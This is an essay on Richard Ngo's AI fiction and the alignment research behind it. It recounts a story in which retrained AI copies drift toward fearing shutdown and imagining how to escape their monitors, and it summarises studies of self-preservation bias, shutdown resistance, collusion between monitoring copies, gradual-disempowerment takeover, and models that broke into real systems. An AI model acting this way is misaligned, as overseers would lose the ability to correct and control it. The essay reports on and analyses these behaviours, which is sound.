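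The moderator replied that if people slowly extend themselves with AI tools, the pattern that makes them who they are is still them when it runs on silicon. The essay on the earring makes a similar argument and cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought psychological continuity matters more than whether someone has, strictly speaking, survived.

Taking small steps helps with only one of these objections. Ngo would not use the destructive teleporter, but his hero's case is different. Most of the man's thinking already happens outside his skull, and he remembers doing it. When his body dies, he loses a component, whereas the teleporter's passenger loses everything at once. This makes the charge of suicide less convincing, provided that the outside parts are really his. But the reader who imagined the house could grant all of this and still object, because an unbroken process can still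 end in something that the man at the start would not recognise as himself.

The merger is harder to explain. If ze were the same person as both the man and Elena, then the man and Elena would be the same person, which they are not. So anyone who thinks the couple live on after the second wedding must mean some kind of continuity rather than strict identity. Ngo makes this easier to accept by having the man emerge again with his own history and voice.

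His love for his younger self doesn't show whether he survived or was replaced, because a replacement with the same memories could feel it too. The assistant's prediction would have come true in either case. Similarly, a person controlled by the earring would have no regrets.

### Who is in charge by the end?

In the happiest part of the story, the minds of the man and Elena "intertwine like the roots of two trees". A reader who grew up among the forests of northern California found this ominous, because trees there choke one another and a fungus that spares the bay trees is killing the oaks. The reader wondered which of the couple had spiritually died, and whether Ngo favoured the merger or was testing his audience.

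Ngo answered that he is a romantic who believes that symbiosis can bring arbitrarily large gains to those who are "careful and skillful enough". Very few people are at present, and he wanted to show what it would be like for AI to supply most of the skill. He suggested that trees strangle one another because they are not intelligent enough to cooperate. He had already used roots to make this point early in the story, where the man's warring desires are plants whose roots have trapped one another. The man frees them with patient help from his meta-self, and only then can he and Elena grow close without either being strangled.

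If AI supplies the skill, the outcome depends on the AI being trustworthy. One reader noted that the story assumes alignment has succeeded and asked which technical or legal arrangements achieved it, but Ngo doesn't say. The same reader asked how the man keeps a job talking to customers when the AIs understand people so well, and where the AIs have gone by the end. The interview offers a possible answer about the job. Ngo suspects that many people already owe their pay more to social and political ties than to useful work, and that such jobs will gradually take over the economy.

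Another reader thought that a world like this would require both the AIs and the society around them to be well aligned. Otherwise, AI might have taken over so softly that nobody noticed. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that appeared in the same month as the story, makes the non-fiction case for that fear. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part, and that this protection weakens as AI replaces them. The meetings between meta-selves are a small example, since a company that can make decisions this way needs its staff less.

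Ngo described a similar path when his interviewers asked for a plausible doom scenario. Rival factions in the United States or China deploy AIs throughout the government to gain an advantage over each other. Human oversight shrinks, copies of the AIs gain control of one institution after another, and there may be no particular moment when humanity loses control. The AIs could turn out to be kind, indifferent or sadistic. Gradual change reassures readers of "The Gentle Romance", but it makes this scenario dangerous because nobody knows when to object.

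One reader expected AIs to build their own civilisation and leave merged humans behind, because minds descended from people would be less flexible. Another predicted that hiveminds would die suddenly, because closer connections would let a destructive idea spread through them in milliseconds. Ngo's hivemind survives its one serious disagreement by splitting up, which is a sensible safeguard if there is time to do it.

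Ngo does not think people can avoid the larger change by refusing every step. "Biological humans are not going to be in charge for forever," he told Hsu, and he hopes upgraded humans will take their place through a careful process. He thinks whatever comes next can be more or less like a successor to humanity, and could even be him, without the biology.

The moderator made a similar argument to a reader who was sure the couple had died. Even if they had, the moderator argued, the beings at the end value much of what people value now and make decisions together well, whereas a more likely future contains nothing remotely like a human copy. The reader agreed this was better than everyone dying, so long as other humans were alive and free in the background, but still found the story horrifying.

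## "The Witching Hour" and "The Witness": copied minds in the power of others

Unlike the man in "The Gentle Romance", the narrators of two of Ngo's stories from 2023 don't get to decide when to copy their minds or merge them with someone else's. "The Witching Hour" follows an AI whose operators retrain and replace it every day. In "The Witness", strangers revive a dead lawyer as an upload to testify at a trial, and run about fifty thousand copies of him without telling him.

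### An AI that lasts one day

"The Witching Hour" runs from Thursday to Monday and follows a new copy of the AI each day. Ngo addresses each copy as "you". The copy's job is to watch a group of servers for unauthorised copies, though it has never found one, and other copies monitor the ones doing this work. The monitoring is very expensive, but the AI earns enough for the humans to afford it.

At the end of a shift, the copy on duty gives its successor a report, answers questions and shuts itself down. The successor has the same mind plus one more day of experience from millions of copies doing all kinds of work. For instance, it knows all about the resignation of Australia's prime minister because copies summarised the news for millions of people.

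The operators need an hour to test each successor, so they stop collecting its training data an hour before the update. The old copy keeps working and thinking during that hour, and the record of it goes into the next day's training. Monday's copy therefore remembers Sunday's shift up to the cutoff and the last hour of Saturday's. The AI privately calls this last hour the witching hour. It feels as if someone else were acting through it.

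A mood can spread overnight, but a thought from the witching hour takes two days to come back:

| Day | What the AI thinks about in its last hour | First copy to remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | Its own shutdown, which seems like going to sleep | Monday's |
| Sunday | Why it does not mind dying | Tuesday's |
| Monday | Penalties that other copies might bring on it | Wednesday's |

On Thursday, someone discovers a message that tricks copies into urgently passing it on. It spreads to millions of them, and the operators have to shut them all down. Friday's copy has only scattered memories of the attack. On Saturday, the AI feels vaguely discontented and begins to think about its own shutdown. It knows that people consider it safe because training it in 24-hour steps is supposed to keep its goals too limited for it to seek power. It agrees, because all it wants is to do a good job.

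By Sunday, the discontent has become agitation. Each copy was only slightly discontented, but the update combined the same small change from millions of them. The effect on behaviour is probably a fraction of a per cent, too little to set off an alarm. The AI learned to think from human writing, so it knows that a human in its place would fight to live. It can't explain why it cares about stopping unauthorised copies today but not about being there to stop them next week, and it reassures itself that its successors share its goals.

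On Monday, the AI remembers Saturday's thoughts, wonders what the agitated copy thought on Sunday night, and becomes afraid. Every copy inherits the memory of every penalty, so it has learned to dread punishment even though it will be gone before anyone could punish it. If forbidden thoughts have entered the training data, some copy will sooner or later act on them. The AI begins to imagine how the copies might escape their overseers' notice, and realises that other copies will have the same ideas.

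The successor then makes contact, and the story ends. Tuesday's copy will remember Sunday's last hour and know whether there was anything to fear, but Monday's copy cannot know and will shut down after the handover. Ngo moved on to a new copy after every earlier shift, but here he stops just before the one that has the answer. The last line is almost the AI's usual greeting, "Hello, what's the news?", but it begins with "Hey". After so many identical handovers, the change could be read as a sign that the routine has already broken.

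In an afterword, Ngo says many elements of the story reflect his thinking about how AIs might take over, but he asks readers to treat it as fiction. He invented the witching hour for the plot and does not expect it to play a role in reality. He thinks AIs trained on a wide enough range of tasks will develop internal states that work somewhat like curiosity, nervousness, loyalty and fear, though he does not expect them to have emotions in the human sense.

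### The research behind the story

Ngo had written about some of the same dangers the year before in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). The paper argued that AGIs trained with the methods of the time could learn goals that conflict with human interests, then seek power to achieve them. Survival helps with almost any goal. Even a machine that only has to fetch coffee must last until it has the coffee, and one with goals that span decades has a reason to survive that long.

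The operators in the story retrain their AI daily to avoid this. Ngo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would work. "Follow instructions" may be simpler for a neural network to represent than "follow instructions until a certain time", so training on short tasks could still produce a goal with no time limit. Sunday's copy runs into the same problem when it cannot explain why it cares about today's shift but not next week's.

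The paper also warns that an AI may respond to penalties by learning which kinds of misbehaviour people fail to notice. If people use one instance of a model to supervise another, the two might collude. The monitoring in "The Witching Hour" depends entirely on copies watching other copies.

For simplicity, the paper assumes that training stops once people start using the AI. A note discusses what might happen if training continued, with the example of an agent that learns to chop down trees and fells them all before it can learn to leave some standing so that the forest regrows. More training might correct a fault, but the correction can come too late. Ngo's story adds a further problem, because the training itself spreads a fault from a few bad days to every copy.

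Researchers have since shown that attitudes in training text can carry over to new situations. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were trained on sample answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. Another AI then questioned the models in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. In one scenario, the model clearly argued for its own preservation, but it did not refuse to cooperate or deceive anyone. The researchers deliberately put this attitude into the examples, whereas Ngo's AI picks it up from stray thoughts scattered through an enormous amount of ordinary work.

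*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar attitude in 23 existing models. Each model was asked whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one, first in the role of the old system and then in the role of the new one. A consistent model would give the same answer both times. In more than 40 per cent of the scenarios, thirteen models favoured whichever system they were playing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5 per cent.

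The result closest to Ngo's story comes from the model Qwen3-30B, which showed less bias when the prompt described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one. The rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent in the standard model. It fell from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent in a version that reasons at length before answering, but that drop is only about as large as the variation between runs. Ngo's AI is calm about shutdown for much the same reason, since it expects to be replaced by a fresher version of itself.

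The models in this test only gave advice about imaginary systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which some leading models kept solving maths problems instead of letting a script shut them down. The resistance disappeared when other researchers told three models exactly how to comply, and also when they explained that a more capable system was going to replace the models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates self-preservation as "weakly plausible" in systems up to mid-2025, meaning that there is some evidence for it but the experiments have serious limitations.

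### The lawyer who keeps waking up

Almost every scene in "The Witness" begins with the same man waking up. He is a defence lawyer who once signed up on a whim for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. In the first scene, a man in a dark suit rings the doorbell and says he is a police officer called Travis. When the lawyer doesn't recognise him and wants to phone the station, Travis snaps his fingers and the scene stops.

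The lawyer wakes again, full of energy, and lets Travis in. Travis makes a book hang in mid-air and gives the lawyer the strength to lift a table with one hand. He then tells him that he died a century ago and is now an upload in a simulated house. When the lawyer asks whether someone has altered his mood to make him more trusting, Travis terminates him.

On the third attempt, the lawyer sees a red flash in the shape of a woman and hears a whisper: "Don't trust them. Don't tell them the truth." He keeps this to himself and agrees to help, because these people have total power over him. Travis tells him that AIs run almost everything, but human judgements still count in parts of the legal system.

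A robot tutor refreshes the lawyer's knowledge of property law, and a woman called Felicity asks him whether taking a spare body he isn't using would be theft or kidnapping. She then asks about someone copying his mind without permission, and he says that would depend on what they meant to do with the copy. In the next scene, he has studied contract law instead, and he asks Felicity what happens next. She lets slip that the team is questioning many copies of him at once and has only about five thousand left. He is furious and mentions the woman in red.

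Felicity calls an emergency meeting. The warning reached the lawyer before the team split him into copies, so every copy remembers it and none of their testimony can be trusted. Travis terminates him again. The lawyer next wakes in a burning house, escapes through the window and meets a man with a baseball bat. The man beats him, shouting that the lawyer has wasted centuries of the computing time allowed for the case and that his own past self has betrayed him. The attacker is Travis, a revived version of the same lawyer who has changed so much that he no longer remembers how he used to think.

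Travis then tries being honest. He admits that the lawyer could never detect a lie, explains that their opponents tampered with his senses last time, and asks for help. The lawyer sees how exhausted he is and agrees.

In the last scene, the lawyer has finished testifying and is watching the trial with the help of a translator. AIs have taken resources from human territory, and the court must decide whether this broke the original treaty between humans and AIs. If the humans lose, AIs can take everything the humans have left. Dozens of copies of Travis argue the human side before judges from an AI faction known for being scrupulously fair. The humans are losing, but Ngo ends the story before the verdict, with the lawyer hoping that "one day I'll wake up to good news".

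### What did he consent to?

The court wants witnesses like the lawyer because the treaty is vague, and someone whose mind formed on old Earth has a better sense of what its words meant. To keep his testimony reliable, the rules forbid Travis's team to alter his senses, read his brain or even analyse his facial expressions. They also restrict what the team can tell him and how it can influence him.

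But the rules don't seem to stop Travis from restarting the lawyer. He discards the copy who wants to phone the police and the one who asks about his mood, then keeps the one who says yes. Travis doesn't need to change the lawyer's mind, because he can restart him until he agrees. The lawyer's agreement also has to cover thousands of copies he has never heard of. Felicity asks him whether a contract should bind a person's copies, and the same question applies to his promise to testify.

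Travis thinks the beating concerns only himself. The lawyer later accepts that, from Travis's perspective, "the only person he was hurting was himself". He also feels guilty about the wasted computing time. But the man on the ground was begging a stranger for his life, and their shared past did not protect him. Travis calls his younger self a scumbag and smashes his knee, unlike the hero of "The Gentle Romance", who looks back at his younger self with love.

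The lawyer's position also resembles that of an AI under test, though this is an interpretation. People who can pause, copy and restart him put him in staged situations, and he can't tell what is real. Travis's advice is to assume that he is free, because otherwise his choices wouldn't matter anyway. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a real counterpart. Testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected the models to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, dismissed strong evidence that its surroundings were real, and in later reruns it stopped only when researchers made it unmistakable that they were real.

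### Could law still protect humans?

"The Witness" reminded one commenter of a Twitter debate, which they quoted, between Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. D'Angelo asked why many AIs couldn't keep one another in check, so that the law still held. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences could verify one another's intentions and so form a coalition, leaving humans out of the balance of power.

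D'Angelo pointed out that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and deal with one another repeatedly, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers "cannot casually exterminate nonlawyers". Another commenter objected that lawyers could do so if the term included the police, soldiers and everyone else who enforces the law.

D'Angelo also thought that AIs with this power wouldn't want to use it. Yudkowsky said that building even one such AI is the alignment problem. He added that if AIs cared about people at all, they could upload everyone and run them on a computer the size of a basketball, using almost no resources. The humans in "The Witness" still have territory and a court that hears their complaints, so something more than slight concern for people must be restraining the AIs.

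Robin Hanson has argued that law is people's best protection against superintelligent machines. A LessWrong writer found this claim more plausible after examining it. Anyone who plans to rob a weak group risks punishment by everyone else, and if the robbery succeeds, those who took part may be the next victims. This deterrent is weaker when the group is easy to single out, because the strong can treat robbing it as a special case. A treaty between humans and AIs makes humans easy to single out in this way.

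Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions, and predict that humans would soon be in charge. They also don't think that robbing people would damage an AI's reputation among other AIs, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs.

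The law professor Peter Salib makes a more hopeful case in episode 44 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2025). He would let capable AIs own property, make contracts and sue. He argues that if humans and AIs can make small, profitable trades day after day, both have more to gain from trading than from war. A promise between them not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would survive to enforce it. Salib accepts that an AI with nothing to fear from humans might attack anyway, unless trading with them were valuable enough.

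The humans in "The Witness" do badly by this test. As far as Ngo shows, the main thing they can offer the AIs is their understanding of old words, which is useful only while the AIs honour the treaty. Travis attributes the human role in the legal system to "historical considerations" without elaborating. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AIs will use courts and help to write, interpret and administer the law, which would challenge theories that base the law's legitimacy on its human origins. In Ngo's future, AIs already sit as judges, and humans depend on them to keep caring what a human treaty meant.

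Ngo's pessimism differs from Yudkowsky's. Ngo's judges take the law seriously, but humans lose ground with every case because the treaty's drafters never imagined the questions courts now have to decide. The most Travis can hope for is a verdict permanently securing a tiny corner of the universe for humanity.
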